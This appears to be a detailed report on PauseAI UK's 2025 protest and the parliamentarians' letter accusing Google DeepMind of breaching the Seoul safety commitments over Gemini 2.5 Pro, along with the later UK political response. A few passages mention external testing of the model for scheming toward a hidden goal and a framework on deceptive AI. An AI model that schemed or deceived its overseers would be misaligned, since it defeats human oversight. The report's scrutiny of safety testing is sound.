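PauseCon took place in Shoreditch, in east London, on 28 and 29 June. Miller's branch ran it for the international organisation, and it was the first time PauseAI had brought together volunteers from around the world. They trained in community building, social media strategy and digital organising. The speakers included Connor Leahy, founder of the AI company Conjecture; Robert Miles, a YouTuber; and David Krueger, an assistant professor at the University of Montreal. PauseAI UK offered accommodation for up to 50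 people. It ruled out lobbying and protesting inside the venue during the weekend, so the volunteers had to wait until Monday to use their training.

The organisers planned the two events together. On the PauseCon page, PauseAI UK told volunteers that having so many of them in one place was a chance "to hold our biggest ever protest" and to get the attention of the press and British politicians. Miller has since written that people sign up for a conference much more readily than for a protest, so the group recruits them for the conference and then directs them to the protest. Bergman, who lobbies Congress on AI, had flown in from Philadelphia.

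The size of the crowd is hard to interpret because about 60 volunteers attended the training and about 60 people attended the protest, and the two groups could have overlapped almost entirely. Some volunteers must have gone home on Sunday and some Londoners must have come only on Monday, but nobody published a breakdown. The turnout shows that PauseAI could bring its most committed members to London from several countries, but it is much weaker evidence of how many Londoners cared about a missing safety report.

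PauseAI called the protest its biggest yet, which is plausible even with 60 people, because Miller says the British branch had never drawn 50 before. In the September newsletter, PauseAI went further and called it "the largest AI safety protest ever", which is harder to check because it depends on which protests count as being about AI safety. A march that PauseAI co-organised in February 2026 was larger, with around 300 people.

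### How the invitation changed

PauseAI changed both its demands and its account of Google's promise while it was preparing the protest. Miller's first invitation, *DeepMind Protest*, dates from when only 20 people had signed up. Its one sentence of explanation calls on DeepMind "to commit to external red-teaming before they release their models". The invitation does not mention Seoul or any broken promise.

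By 21 June, the invitation had grown into a full statement of the case against Google. PauseAI later revised it again:

| | Copy of 21 June | Later copy |
|---|---|---|
| What Google promised in Seoul | Rigorous testing "with independent third-party evaluators before release" | Rigorous testing, and to "consider" the results of independent evaluators "as appropriate" |
| What Google should do now | "Conduct proper external testing" before release and publish the results | Publish "timely and transparent reports" on its own pre-deployment testing |
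| Google's pledges to the White House and under the G7 code | Google appears to have violated these too | Google appears to have violated these too, "at least in spirit" |
| Numbered demands | None | Three |

The correction in the first row matters most. If Google had promised independent testing before release, PauseAI would have had a simple case. Google had given no indication that anyone outside the company tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before 25 March, so it would have had to name an outside tester or admit that it had broken its promise. But under the actual wording of paragraph I, a company could release a model without outside testing and still argue that it had complied.

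Under the old wording, Google's spokespeople could also have replied, correctly, that the company never made that promise, and then ignored the stronger complaint that it had published its safety results late and failed to explain who was involved. After the correction, PauseAI based its case on that stronger complaint, so its main request changed from outside testing to the publication of reports.

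PauseAI made these changes in stages. PauseAI (2025) kept the first version of its protest page in a public archive of edits. That version has the three numbered demands alongside the old description of the promise, so for a time PauseAI was asking Google to name its testers while telling readers that Google had promised to use them. The group clearly had the right text before the protest, because its timeline quotes "as appropriate". But the timeline shortens the clause to "consider results from […] external evaluations", which leaves out "internal and" and makes the sentence seem to be about outsiders alone.

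The date of the correction is uncertain. The later copy of the invitation dates from after the protest but still describes it as upcoming. It also moves the meeting point from King's Cross Square to Granary Square, which would have helped only people who hadn't yet set out. PauseAI therefore probably revised the page in the last nine days before the protest, though it may have changed the sentence about evaluators separately. It added no note to alert people who had already signed up.

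The Tribune's coverage shows how the invitation's old wording could spread. On 27 June, Foot reported that companies had made commitments in Seoul "to allow independent bodies to test models before they were released". A week later, Loubser described a promise of rigorous testing and full transparency, and did not mention independent bodies. Loubser's description resembles the invitation's newer wording, while Foot's resembles the old wording and gave readers of the local paper the impression that Google had promised something it had not.

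Even the corrected invitation overstates PauseAI's case in two places. It keeps the phrase "full transparency", although paragraph VII of the commitments allows exceptions. It also still says that Google had made vague references to external testers "but provided no details". That was true in May, but Google gave some details in its technical report of 17 June. Google still did not name the testers, which is the narrower complaint PauseAI makes in its timeline.

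### A small request from a group with a large aim

Each of the three demands on the final invitation addressed something PauseAI thought had gone wrong with Gemini 2.5 Pro. PauseAI's timeline quotes Google's head of product for Gemini, who told TechCrunch on 3 April that the company had not published a model card because it considered the release "experimental". PauseAI asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public could use it, which would have prevented Google from using that label to postpone a report. It also asked for a published timeline for safety reports, which would have given the public a date to hold Google to during the 22 days without a model card. Finally, it wanted Google to name the government agencies and independent bodies that test each model and say exactly when they do so, because Google had referred to outside testers and "a government body" without naming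 either.

PauseAI called its demands "simple", saying Google only had to honour promises it had already made. This slightly overstates the case, since two of the three demands go beyond the Seoul text. Still, Google could have agreed to all three without delaying a model or changing how it trained one. It would have given up some freedom over when to publish and some confidentiality about its testers.

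This was a very modest request from a group that wants to halt frontier AI development, and PauseAI did not hide that aim in its invitation. Even so, Shu wrote that the group's name might mislead readers and that PauseAI was not specifically in favour of a moratorium. She was wrong, but a protest about safety reports could easily give that impression.

In the invitation, PauseAI justifies the smaller request with an argument about precedent. It concedes that "today's AI models aren't dangerous enough to cause mass destruction", but argues that capabilities could jump without warning, so developers need to test every generation thoroughly. It also argues that competition will put more pressure on developers as the stakes rise. If companies can ignore their commitments while the risks are low and the commitments are easy to keep, PauseAI reasons, the public has little hope of holding them to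 anything later.

An advantage of the argument is that people can accept it without believing that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. Its weak point is the assumption that a company's behaviour when the stakes are low predicts its behaviour when they are high. A company might be careless about paperwork for a model it considers safe and much stricter with one that worries it. PauseAI could reply that outsiders could not tell, because they would be relying on the company's own judgement about which models are worrying.

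Miller's tactical reason for backing lesser measures, that they can bring influence and credibility, applied here too. But he writes that campaigners have "large short-term incentives to water down our demands", and he thinks that giving in to those incentives would make the group less effective in the long run. He is glad that the group's name commits it to a pause, whatever it is asking for at the time. PauseAI's letter to Hassabis in August repeated the three demands.

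### What the protesters talked about

The protesters talked about much more than safety reports. Bergman told Loubser that AI would turn out "bad as in kill you and your kids" unless people quickly united to get it regulated. Tom Bibby, who handles PauseAI's communications, said he didn't want to frighten anyone, then called it "an incredibly likely scenario" that everyone would die if anyone built an AI that people can't control. According to the invitation, current models could not cause mass destruction. That is compatible with Bibby's statement, which was about future systems, but someone who read only the Tribune could easily have missed the distinction.

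Hughes also spoke about jobs, which none of the three demands would protect. She said that law graduates in Germany were finding it harder to get work because firms were using AI for tasks they once gave to new recruits, and that call centres, supermarkets and the professions would all be affected. She referred to studies that Loubser's article does not identify.

PauseAI UK mixes these subjects deliberately. In his 2026 review, Miller writes that many people find job losses or autonomous weapons more motivating than extinction because they are easier to picture. The group treats such concerns as important in themselves and as "a good stepping stone" towards its main one. This is a sensible way to build a movement, but it made the purpose of the protest less clear to outsiders. Loubser opened her article with the warning that AI could wipe everybody out, and explained the Seoul commitments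 only after quoting Bergman at length.

Hughes and Miller also aimed their remarks at politicians in Westminster. Hughes said the protest reminded Google that people were paying attention "even if the politicians are letting things slide". Miller said politicians could no longer claim ignorance, because experts had already warned them.

### Earlier protests, and whether this one was the first of its kind

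PauseAI had protested outside DeepMind before. Its plan for a protest there in May 2023 (PauseAI, 2023) included two sessions at the office, on Friday 19 and Monday 22 May, and recruitment outside an effective altruism conference on the weekend between them. The organisers hoped for up to 30 people and wanted a moratorium on developing artificial general intelligence. They promised to be "informative, inclusive and even humorous".

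Loubser remembers it as a two-man protest by Alistair Stewart and Joseph Miller. Valentine Jones writes in *Warning… 'governments are racing ahead' with AI* that the pair set up a table and a banner and handed out academic papers and chocolate brownies. She calls it the first PauseAI protest in the UK. It may have been the first anywhere, since PauseAI's list of past protests puts it just before the Brussels protest, which the organisation elsewhere calls its first public action. The list runs to February 2024 and names DeepMind only once, but it also includes three London protests from the summer of 2023 without giving their venues.

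PauseAI UK was small at the start of 2025. Valentine Jones reported that around 20 people met in Parliament Square in February to call for a treaty to pause AI development. The June crowd was about three times as large but, unlike the February protest, it could draw on people attending an international conference.

Business Insider described the June protest as PauseAI's first over this issue, and the other evidence supports that. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March, so the February rally could not have been about that release. PauseAI's list of milestones includes no other protest between February and June. Shu recorded demonstrations around the world from 1 June to mid-July, on subjects ranging from voice cloning to military contracts, and none of the others concerned the Seoul commitments.

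No other protest making the same charge has come to light for the rest of 2025. The closest is a hunger strike that Michaël Trazzi began outside DeepMind's office on 5 September. Waite (2025) reported in *Meet the protesters staging a hunger strike to prevent AI ‘catastrophe’* that Trazzi had one concrete demand, which was for Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if all the other major companies in the West and China did the same. PauseAI expressed respect for the hunger strikers but said they were acting on their own behalf.

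## The parliamentarians' letter of 29 August 2025

PauseAI UK persuaded 63 parliamentarians to sign an open letter to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, which it published on 29 August 2025, two months after the protest. Like the protesters in King's Cross, they accused the company of failing to honour the Seoul commitments, and they made the same three demands.

PauseAI UK wrote the letter and published it on the page *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which says that volunteers emailed their MPs and asked them to sign. Those emails can explain only some of the signatures, because 49 of the signatories were not MPs. Of those 49, 22 were members of the House of Lords, who have no constituents.

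The group also gave the letter to TIME before publishing it. This let the magazine question Google, which admitted that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with UK AISI only after the model's release.

### The argument

The signatories allege a breach of paragraph VIII, in which Google promised to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments help to assess its models. As evidence, they say that Google published no safety report when it released the model, that the model card that followed had no substantive detail about external evaluations, and that Google would not confirm to journalists whether bodies such as UK AISI had taken part in the testing.

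Of these, the missing report is the weakest evidence that Google breached paragraph VIII, since a company could explain who tested its model without publishing any results. It fits better under paragraph VII, the general promise of transparency. The signatories quote that promise too, but paragraph VIII is the only one they cite by number when they accuse Google of a breach.

The letter is less precise than the background document that accompanied it. In the background document, PauseAI dates the first model card to 16 April and notes that Google later published further technical reports. The letter says the card appeared "a month later" and omits the technical report of 17 June, which had been public for ten weeks when the letter came out. That report named no outside testers, but someone who read only the letter would think that Google had disclosed nothing since April.

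The parliamentarians have a stronger case in rejecting the label "experimental". When anyone on the internet can use a model, they argue, "it has been deployed in every meaningful sense". Google's head of product for Gemini had described experimental releases as a limited way to collect feedback before the full launch. But TIME reports that when she said this, on 3 April, Google had already rolled the model out to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. The Seoul commitments do not define deployment, so Google was free to propose a narrow definition, but it is hard to think of a sensible one that would exclude a release on that scale.

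The signatories also worry about precedent. They write that Google helped to establish these standards and is now "among the first to abandon them", and ask how anyone can expect other companies to take the standards seriously. "Abandon" is a strong word for what Google did, which was to publish late and leave out names. Google was also not the first company to publish late. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and, according to TIME, published the safety report 22 days later, the same delay as between Gemini 2.5 Pro and its first model card. The argument works better as the weaker claim that each company that reports late without consequences makes it easier for the next one to do so.

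The signatories remind Hassabis that he has said artificial general intelligence, software that could match people at any cognitive task, may arrive within five years. They add that leading researchers "such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio" put the chance that AI could cause human extinction at 10% or more. For that figure, the background document cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,000 AI researchers in which half gave an answer of at least 10%. The survey's reported share ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on how the question was worded, so "half" is the top of the range.

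These estimates help explain why a legislator might care about a late report, and they make the letter more alarming than the June invitation, but they are irrelevant to whether Google broke a promise.

The letter contains no call for a pause. A politician who wanted British AI companies to grow as fast as possible could have signed it because they thought Google should keep its word. So the 63 signatures are evidence of support for holding Google to the Seoul commitments, but not much evidence of support for PauseAI's larger aim.

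### Who signed

A recount of the published list confirms the total of 63:

| Legislature | Signatories | Members | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| House of Commons | 14 | 650 | 2.2% |
| House of Lords | 22 (20 peers and 2 bishops) | over 800 | under 3% |
| Scottish Parliament | 10 | 129 | 7.8% |
| Welsh Senedd | 7 | 60 | 11.7% |
| Northern Ireland Assembly | 10 | 90 | 11.1% |

TIME and Nolan both put the number of signatories at 60 rather than 63, and neither explains the difference. They may have rounded down, or TIME may have seen the letter before the last three people signed. Miller has used "60", "over 60" and "63" at different times, so nobody seems to dispute the total.

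PauseAI UK says the signatories come from more than ten parties, which matches the list of names. They include members of Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats, the Greens, the Scottish National Party and Plaid Cymru. Signatories from Northern Ireland include members of the Democratic Unionists, the Ulster Unionists, the Social Democratic and Labour Party, Alliance and People Before Profit. That makes eleven parties, or twelve if the Scottish Greens are counted separately. Baroness Kidron and several other peers belong to no party.

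Fourteen MPs signed the letter, including all four Greens and all four Plaid Cymru MPs. The others were three Labour MPs, two Conservatives and one independent, Iqbal Mohamed. No Liberal Democrat, SNP or Reform UK MP signed. Labour had about 400 MPs and was the only party able to pass a law on AI, so three Labour signatures gave the government little reason to worry about a rebellion.

The other 636 MPs did not necessarily disagree. It is unclear how many of them the volunteers contacted, and the list doesn't distinguish MPs who never answered an email from those who read the letter and objected to it. Ministers rarely sign campaign letters, and some backbenchers avoid them on principle. Equally, signing takes very little effort and doesn't show that an MP had read Google's model cards. The list shows that PauseAI UK could find some sympathetic politicians in nearly every party, but it can't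 be used to estimate opinion in the Commons.

A large share of the signatories, 27, sat in the devolved legislatures in Edinburgh, Cardiff and Belfast. They could add to the embarrassment for Google, but they could not vote on a bill at Westminster or question a UK minister there.

PauseAI UK also says on its page that four civil society organisations supported the letter. Neither the letter nor the list of signatories names them, and TIME does not mention them, so their identities are unknown.

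### The reasons they gave

Six signatories supplied statements for PauseAI UK's page. Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary, said that if companies like Google treat the commitments as optional, "we risk a dangerous race to deploy increasingly powerful AI without proper ...".

Baroness Kidron, a digital rights campaigner, said voluntary promises "only work if they're transparent", which for her meant that outsiders should know the timeline of the tests and who carried them out. Her statement is the closest to the letter's demands.

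Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, objected to experimental releases. He told TIME to imagine a carmaker that put a vehicle on sale and asked the public for feedback "when they crash or when they bump into pedestrians". The comparison fits Google's explanation fairly well, since its head of product had said that one purpose of the release was to collect users' feedback. But it also suggests that Google had done no testing, and she had said that the company had already run its safety tests. The two cases differ more in who checks the work, because a carmaker has to satisfy a regulator before it can sell a new model and Google could rely on its own checks.

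Croft also questioned whether Google could have found it difficult to publish a report on time. He wanted to know how much of its AI investment was going into "public safety and reassurance" and how much into computing power.

In the other three statements, Baroness Chakrabarti, Ben Lake and Sir Desmond Swayne call for openness about how Google tests its models. All six statements are complaints about a powerful company's accountability, and none mentions extinction or a pause. This helps to explain why a Conservative like Swayne and the whole Green parliamentary party signed the same letter.

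### Questions to ministers

MPs had started asking the government about Google's promise before the letter and before the protest. Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), a page on a website that republishes parliamentary records, shows that on 24 June 2025 an MP asked whether the technology secretary would talk to Google about its compliance with the Seoul commitments. On 2 July, two days after the protest, he was asked what assessment he had made of Google's compliance in relation to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

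Feryal Clark, a junior technology minister, gave identical answers to both questions, according to Parallel Parliament. She said the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements", and the institute was still talking to the major developers about their safety frameworks. She also welcomed Google's latest framework, which dealt with the risk of deceptive AI, and its plans to publish safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

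She did not give the assessment that the second question had asked for. She praised Google's safety framework, which was not the subject of the complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro. An MP who asked how the government would make all the signatories honour their promises received a shortened version of the same reply, which Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reproduces.

UK AISI was part of Clark's department, so officials could have asked their own colleagues whether and when it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. Parliament learned nothing about the testing from the July answers, and the public had to wait for Google's reply to TIME.

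In January 2026, an MP pointed out that Google DeepMind had given the institute pre-deployment access to its next major model, Gemini 3, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on which models it is testing or can access, citing commercial and security sensitivities. He added only that the institute aims to publish results where it can, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

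That answer makes paragraph VIII more important. If the government won't say which models it has tested, the public depends on the developers to do so, and they promised in the Seoul commitments to explain it. Google could also use the answer to argue that its government partner preferred confidentiality, a defence it does not seem to have used in 2025. That defence would be stronger for withholding details of the tests than for withholding the fact that they took place, which Google disclosed to TIME without apparent difficulty.

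After the government and Google DeepMind signed a memorandum on working together, peers also asked about Google. One asked how the government would ensure proper safety evaluation and transparency. Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025) shows that the minister, Baroness Lloyd, replied on 29 December 2025 that the memorandum was non-binding and that its aims included closer work with the institute. In February 2026 she said that Google DeepMind would give the institute "priority technical access" to its frontier models, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The phrase doesn't specify when access begins, although it sounds like a promise of access before release.

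### The Westminster Hall debate

On 10 December 2025, MPs debated AI safety for about 90 minutes in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber, where members debate without voting. PauseAI UK says it proposed the debate, sent all MPs a briefing and drafted some of the speeches. The Hansard text on Parallel Parliament (2025) confirms at least part of this. Iqbal Mohamed, who opened the debate, thanked Miller and Jonathan Bostock of PauseAI for helping him prepare and urged colleagues to read the group's briefing.

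PauseAI UK has also said that "several" of the MPs who signed the letter spoke in the debate. Hansard records two, Mohamed and Ben Lake. Neither mentioned the letter, and nobody mentioned the Seoul commitments or the missing report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Mohamed mentioned Google DeepMind when praising Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper for their Nobel Prize-winning work on protein structures.

Mohamed wanted a cross-party AI bill and perhaps a select committee devoted to AI, which went further than asking one company for better reports. He complained that UK AISI relies on companies' "good will" and that a sandwich faces more regulation than AI companies do, a version of the comparison Ella Hughes had made at the June protest. He also quoted Hinton as putting the existential risk above 50%, much higher than the figure in the letter. By December, Lake was calling for a worldwide ban on developing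 superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. This was much closer to PauseAI's main goal than his August request that Google be open about who tests its systems.

Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP who had not signed the letter, came closest to making its complaint. She said she did not "completely agree with the Government that AI companies are conforming with international agreements", and that she had asked written questions about the matter. She wanted an AI bill with a timetable, and asked whether it would require developers to evaluate frontier models in advance and be transparent about safety. Such a law would legally require much of what Google promised in Seoul.

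Other non-signatories wanted tougher rules too. Shockat Adam, an independent, recalled Rishi Sunak's view at Bletchley that AI companies should not mark their own homework, and asked for a stronger statutory remit for the institute. Neil Duncan-Jordan, another Labour MP, objected to a handful of companies deciding humanity's future "behind closed doors". Support for regulation in the Commons was wider than the letter's 14 signatories, although MPs who choose to attend a debate on AI safety are not a representative sample either. Several of them used their three minutes to discuss chatbots, deepfakes or copyright.

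Narayan, replying for the government, said that regulators should deal with most AI at the point of use, under existing laws such as those on data protection and equality. On the most advanced models, he pointed to the institute, which had tested more than 30 of them and passed its findings to the developers. On a bill, he said that the government does "not speculate on legislation", and promised to keep Parliament informed about the timing of any consultation. He did not respond to Dodds's doubt about international agreements.

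Signatories Baroness Kennedy and Sir Desmond Swayne had a more direct opportunity six weeks later, when the Joint Committee on Human Rights, on which both sat, questioned Alexandria Walden, Google's global head of human rights, on 21 January 2026. The committee's transcript, *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025), has the wrong year in its heading. Swayne asked about transparency, but only whether people should be able to tell when a service uses AI. Walden called transparency "core to the values of Google" and gave the example of model cards, which she described as an overview, for a more technical audience, of a model and its tests.

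Nobody asked why the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro had been three weeks late, though that would have been a natural moment to do so. Kennedy instead pressed Walden on who should be liable when an AI system gives false information. The omission is weak evidence, because votes in the Commons kept interrupting the session and the chair had to cut questions short. Still, the letter's complaint does not appear to have become a lasting priority even for people who had signed it.

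### The law at the end of 2026

The government's position on legislation became vaguer after the summer of 2025. Labour had promised "binding regulation" of the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, and Kyle had made a campaign pledge on safety tests. Clark told an MP on 8 July 2025 that the government "will bring forward AI legislation" to deliver on the manifesto, despite the delay reported in February, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

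As of 17 November, a minister in the Lords could not confirm the timing of any such bill, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025). In the December debate, the Conservative spokesman Ben Spencer said the new technology secretary had suggested there would be no general AI law in the current Parliament. Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, had heard the same evidence but was more hopeful. She said the secretary had promised to legislate where needed but had not committed to an AI bill.

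On 4 June 2026, peers debated an AI regulation bill championed by Lord Holmes, and Lord McNally, who had signed the letter, was among the speakers, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). Westminster Brief's *AI Regulation Bill* records another speaker's complaint that ministers were legislating on cybersecurity but had "hesitated on a comparable approach to AI safety". Eleven months after Clark promised a law, the speaker asked when ministers would begin the consultation that would come before it.

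Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government wanted to be a global leader on AI regulation but was struggling to agree on how far its rules should go. Four days later, the government announced measures against AI-related threats in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026). These included changes to existing laws and new arrangements for responding to incidents, according to *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026).

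A Commons select committee thought that Britain needed much more. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* lists ten gaps that the committee found in British safeguards. Several of them would have mattered in the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro:

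- no legal power to get access to models;
- no independent verification of what developers claim about safety;
- no compulsory, independently scrutinised safety assessment before a high-risk system is deployed.

The committee wanted a new regulator, separate from UK AISI, with the power to delay or prohibit a release. It also wanted the rules to apply during model development. Developers' duties would then begin before deployment, so the argument over "experimental" releases would matter much less.

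Burnham addressed the subject before another committee on 30 November. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* set out four "guardrails" that he wanted countries to agree on during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. One would have developers be open with governments and the public about risks, and another would let independent experts check how developers manage them. Both are close to what Google and the other companies had accepted in Seoul two and a half years earlier. Burnham acknowledged that the existing approach might not always be enough, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). For the time being, though, he asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluations.

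He had raised the risks with Hassabis in person two days earlier. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* warned that, judging by his first four months in office, his timetable could change dramatically. At the start of December 2026, a developer could still release a frontier model in Britain without first giving UK AISI access, and no British law specifically required it to publish a safety report.

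## Google's replies and the press coverage

Google defended itself only when reporters asked for comment. In April 2025 it promised that a safety report was coming, and in August it instead said it was fulfilling the Seoul commitments.

| Date (2025) | Who asked | What Google answered | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Fortune | It had tested the model before release, and a report was "forthcoming" | When the report would appear; whether any government institute had tested the model |
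| 3 April | TechCrunch | It had published no model card because the release was experimental | Why a release open to every user counted as experimental |
| 17 April (date of article) | Fortune | Talk of broken commitments was "inaccurate" | Which commitments it meant and how it had kept them |
| June | Business Insider | No reply | Everything |
| 27 June and 4 July (dates of articles) | Islington Tribune | It was committed to safety and would go on changing how it tests and reports | Anything about Seoul or Gemini 2.5 Pro |
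| 29 August | TIME and Fortune | It was fulfilling the Seoul commitments, and UK AISI and others had tested Gemini 2.5 | Exactly when each outsider had the model, and what each found |

### The first questions

The earliest known complaint about the missing safety report appeared in late March, within days of the launch, in the AI newsletter Transformer. Its author called the release "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory" and noted that Google's announcement did not contain the word "safety". Without a model card, he argued, outsiders could not tell whether Google had run any safety tests. He asked Google DeepMind for comment but had received no response when he published. When OpenAI released Deep Research without a report, it had at least given him some information about its tests.

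A Google spokesperson told Fortune by email on 2 April that the model had been through "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" before release, as Nolan and Kahn reported a week later. "Assurance evaluations" appears to be Google's name for tests by employees outside the team that builds the model, so both kinds were internal. PauseAI read the statement the same way. *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, the background document to its letter, mentions "internal pre-release testing within Google". PauseAI's timeline leaves out the word "internal", which makes Google's claim sound a little broader than it was.

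Fortune had also asked whether UK AISI or its American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute, had evaluated the model, but Google's statement did not cover this. Nolan and Kahn concluded that Google was "potentially" violating its promise to explain how outsiders take part in its risk assessments.

PauseAI based its most serious charge on that unanswered question, but was less cautious than the reporters. It wrote on its protest page that Google "refused to answer", and in its timeline that Google had "explicitly violated" the promise. Sending a statement that skips a question is not quite the same as refusing to answer it. Still, Google could have replied at any time in the following months, and it had an obvious reason to once a national magazine had suggested that its silence might break a promise.

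Transformer and Fortune both gave more weight to another promise Google had made to the Biden administration in July 2023. Google had agreed to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases" of models more powerful than the industry's current best. The reports were to include results on dangerous capabilities, where it could responsibly disclose them.

This wording is more awkward for Google than the Seoul text, because a model that anyone can use has plainly had a public release, whereas a company can argue about whether an experimental release is a deployment. But the passages reporters quoted contain no deadline, so Google could have made the same argument about timing. By choosing to campaign on Seoul, PauseAI gave up the clearer wording but could cite a promise that the British government had helped to arrange, which was presumably more useful for recruiting British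 politicians.

### What "experimental" meant

Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch on 3 April that the release was experimental. According to TIME, she described such releases as limited and said that Google had already run safety tests and would describe them in a model card published at the production launch.

The release was hardly limited by then. On 25 March, Google had offered the model in AI Studio, its developer platform, and to paying subscribers in the Gemini app. Four days later it opened the model to everyone who used the app. The Gemini team wrote in the announcement on X that "we want to get our most intelligent model into more people's hands asap" (Android Authority, 2025). Google's monthly round-up, *The latest AI news we announced in March*, listed this as an achievement, with "experimental" in brackets after the model's name. Doshi spoke to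 TechCrunch five days after the wider rollout, so she can't have been describing only the first few days.

She was right in one sense. Non-paying users could send fewer requests than subscribers, according to Engadget's *Google’s new experimental AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is now available*, and subscribers could give the model much longer inputs. Google had said in its launch post that it would introduce pricing within weeks, so that customers could use the model at higher volumes for "scaled production use". "Experimental" therefore had a real commercial meaning, roughly that businesses should not yet build large products on the model.

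But limiting the number of requests does little to reduce the risks that a safety report is supposed to cover. Someone looking for help with a cyber-attack may need only a few good answers, and could have got them for free.

Google published the first model card while the model was still a preview, which is earlier than Doshi's explanation might suggest. Either Google counted the preview as the production launch or it decided not to wait. If the tests were already complete, as Doshi claimed, the delay is harder to excuse, because Google only had to write up the results. She did not specify which tests.

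### Where "inaccurate" comes from

Experts had said that Google broke promises it made to the US government and at international summits when it released the model without documentation. A Google spokesperson told Fortune by email that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate". Kahn and Nolan reported this reply on 17 April, the day after the first model card appeared.

The article gives no argument for Google's denial. Google told the reporters that a fuller technical report would follow, so it may have meant that it had not broken its promise to report as long as the report was coming. That is a possible defence for a commitment without a deadline, but nobody at Google is on record as making it.

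The quotation later reappeared in coverage of the parliamentarians' letter, which could mislead readers about its date. The news aggregator Briefly carries what looks like an early version of Fortune's August article, titled *Google violated AI safety commitments British lawmakers say in an open letter*. This version contains the line about "inaccurate" suggestions and correctly presents it as an earlier statement by Google. In the version on Fortune's own site, Nolan includes a new statement that Google sent on the day of the letter. Fortune probably used the April quotation until the new one arrived. Google's denial was more than four months old when the parliamentarians published their letter, so it was not a response to them.

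### Two quiet months

Google did not reply to Business Insider in June, but it gave the Islington Tribune a generic statement. After the protest, Loubser quoted a spokesperson as saying that Google was committed to developing AI "safely and securely to benefit society" and would "continue to evolve our model testing and reporting".

The second phrase is somewhat relevant to the dispute, because the Seoul preamble lets companies change their approach if they publish their reasons. If Google had decided to report on experimental models later than on finished ones, this would have been a good moment to say so and explain why. The spokesperson mentioned neither the commitments nor the model. Loubser's article did not name Gemini 2.5 Pro either, so her readers could not connect the statement to a particular release.

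Google could have given a better answer by pointing to its technical report, but the spokesperson did not mention it.

### The August statement

On Friday 29 August, the day PauseAI UK published the letter, Google sent almost the same reply to two American magazines. A spokesperson told TIME that Google was fulfilling the Seoul commitments and that, as part of its development process, its models undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers", adding that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". Google described the testing to Nolan in the same words and said it stood by its testing and reporting processes.

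This was the first time Google had publicly named a government body that had tested the model, and it came almost five months after Fortune asked.

Most people who read the statement would assume that UK AISI had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before its public release. Nolan's article does not correct that assumption, because it does not say when the institute had access. Google told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute only after the release on 25 March.

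Google's two claims can both be true. Google kept developing Gemini 2.5 after March and released new previews in May and June, so tests in those months could have been part of its "development process". "Gemini 2.5" also refers to a family of models, while the parliamentarians were complaining about one release of one model. But if the statement is accurate only in that sense, it isn't evidence that the institute checked the model before Google released it.

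The disclosure also suggests why Google may have said nothing in April. If the institute did not yet have the model when Fortune first asked, an honest answer would have made the story worse for Google, but by August Google could say it had shared the model. This is only a guess, because Google has not said when it shared the model, and the institute could have received it on 26 March or in June. Google also did not say which version the institute tested, what the institute found or whether Google changed anything as a result.

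Google also did not answer the other half of Fortune's question, which was about the American institute. This omission is easy to miss because the letter and most of the later coverage focused on Britain.

Google named three other testers to TIME: Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour; Dreadnode, which works on AI and hacking; and Vaultis. It described them as part of a "diverse group of external experts", so the list is incomplete. The names fit the technical report Google had published in June, in which one unnamed group tested whether the model would scheme in pursuit of a hidden goal, which is Apollo's speciality, and others looked at cyber-attacks. Google did not match names to findings, so this pairing is an inference.

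TIME's article does not say when the three organisations got access. Google's remark to TIME about timing covered only UK AISI, which received the model after its release. Google wrote in the technical report that outside groups had concentrated on the May version, which gives some support to the natural assumption that the three also received the model after release. One of them could have had an early version in March, but Google would then have had every reason to mention it.

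### No reply from Hassabis

The parliamentarians ended their letter by telling Hassabis that they awaited his response "and concrete actions". No public reply from him is known. PauseAI UK's page for the letter still showed none in June 2026, and the group would have had good reason to add one, whether to claim a success or to criticise it. He may have written to some of the signatories privately, but the only known public answer to the 63 parliamentarians came from a company spokesperson through the press.

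In October 2026, the Commons business committee questioned Google DeepMind and three other AI companies about safety. Representatives of OpenAI and Anthropic told the committee that voluntary commitments were not enough, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026). When the MPs directly asked Owen Larter of Google DeepMind whether he supported a mandatory legal framework, he replied that the company's priority was to work on standards.

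At the same hearing, UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute could not stop a company from releasing a model, even one it considered dangerous. So a year after the letter, Google still preferred the kind of arrangement that had let it decide when UK AISI received Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### How the story reached TIME

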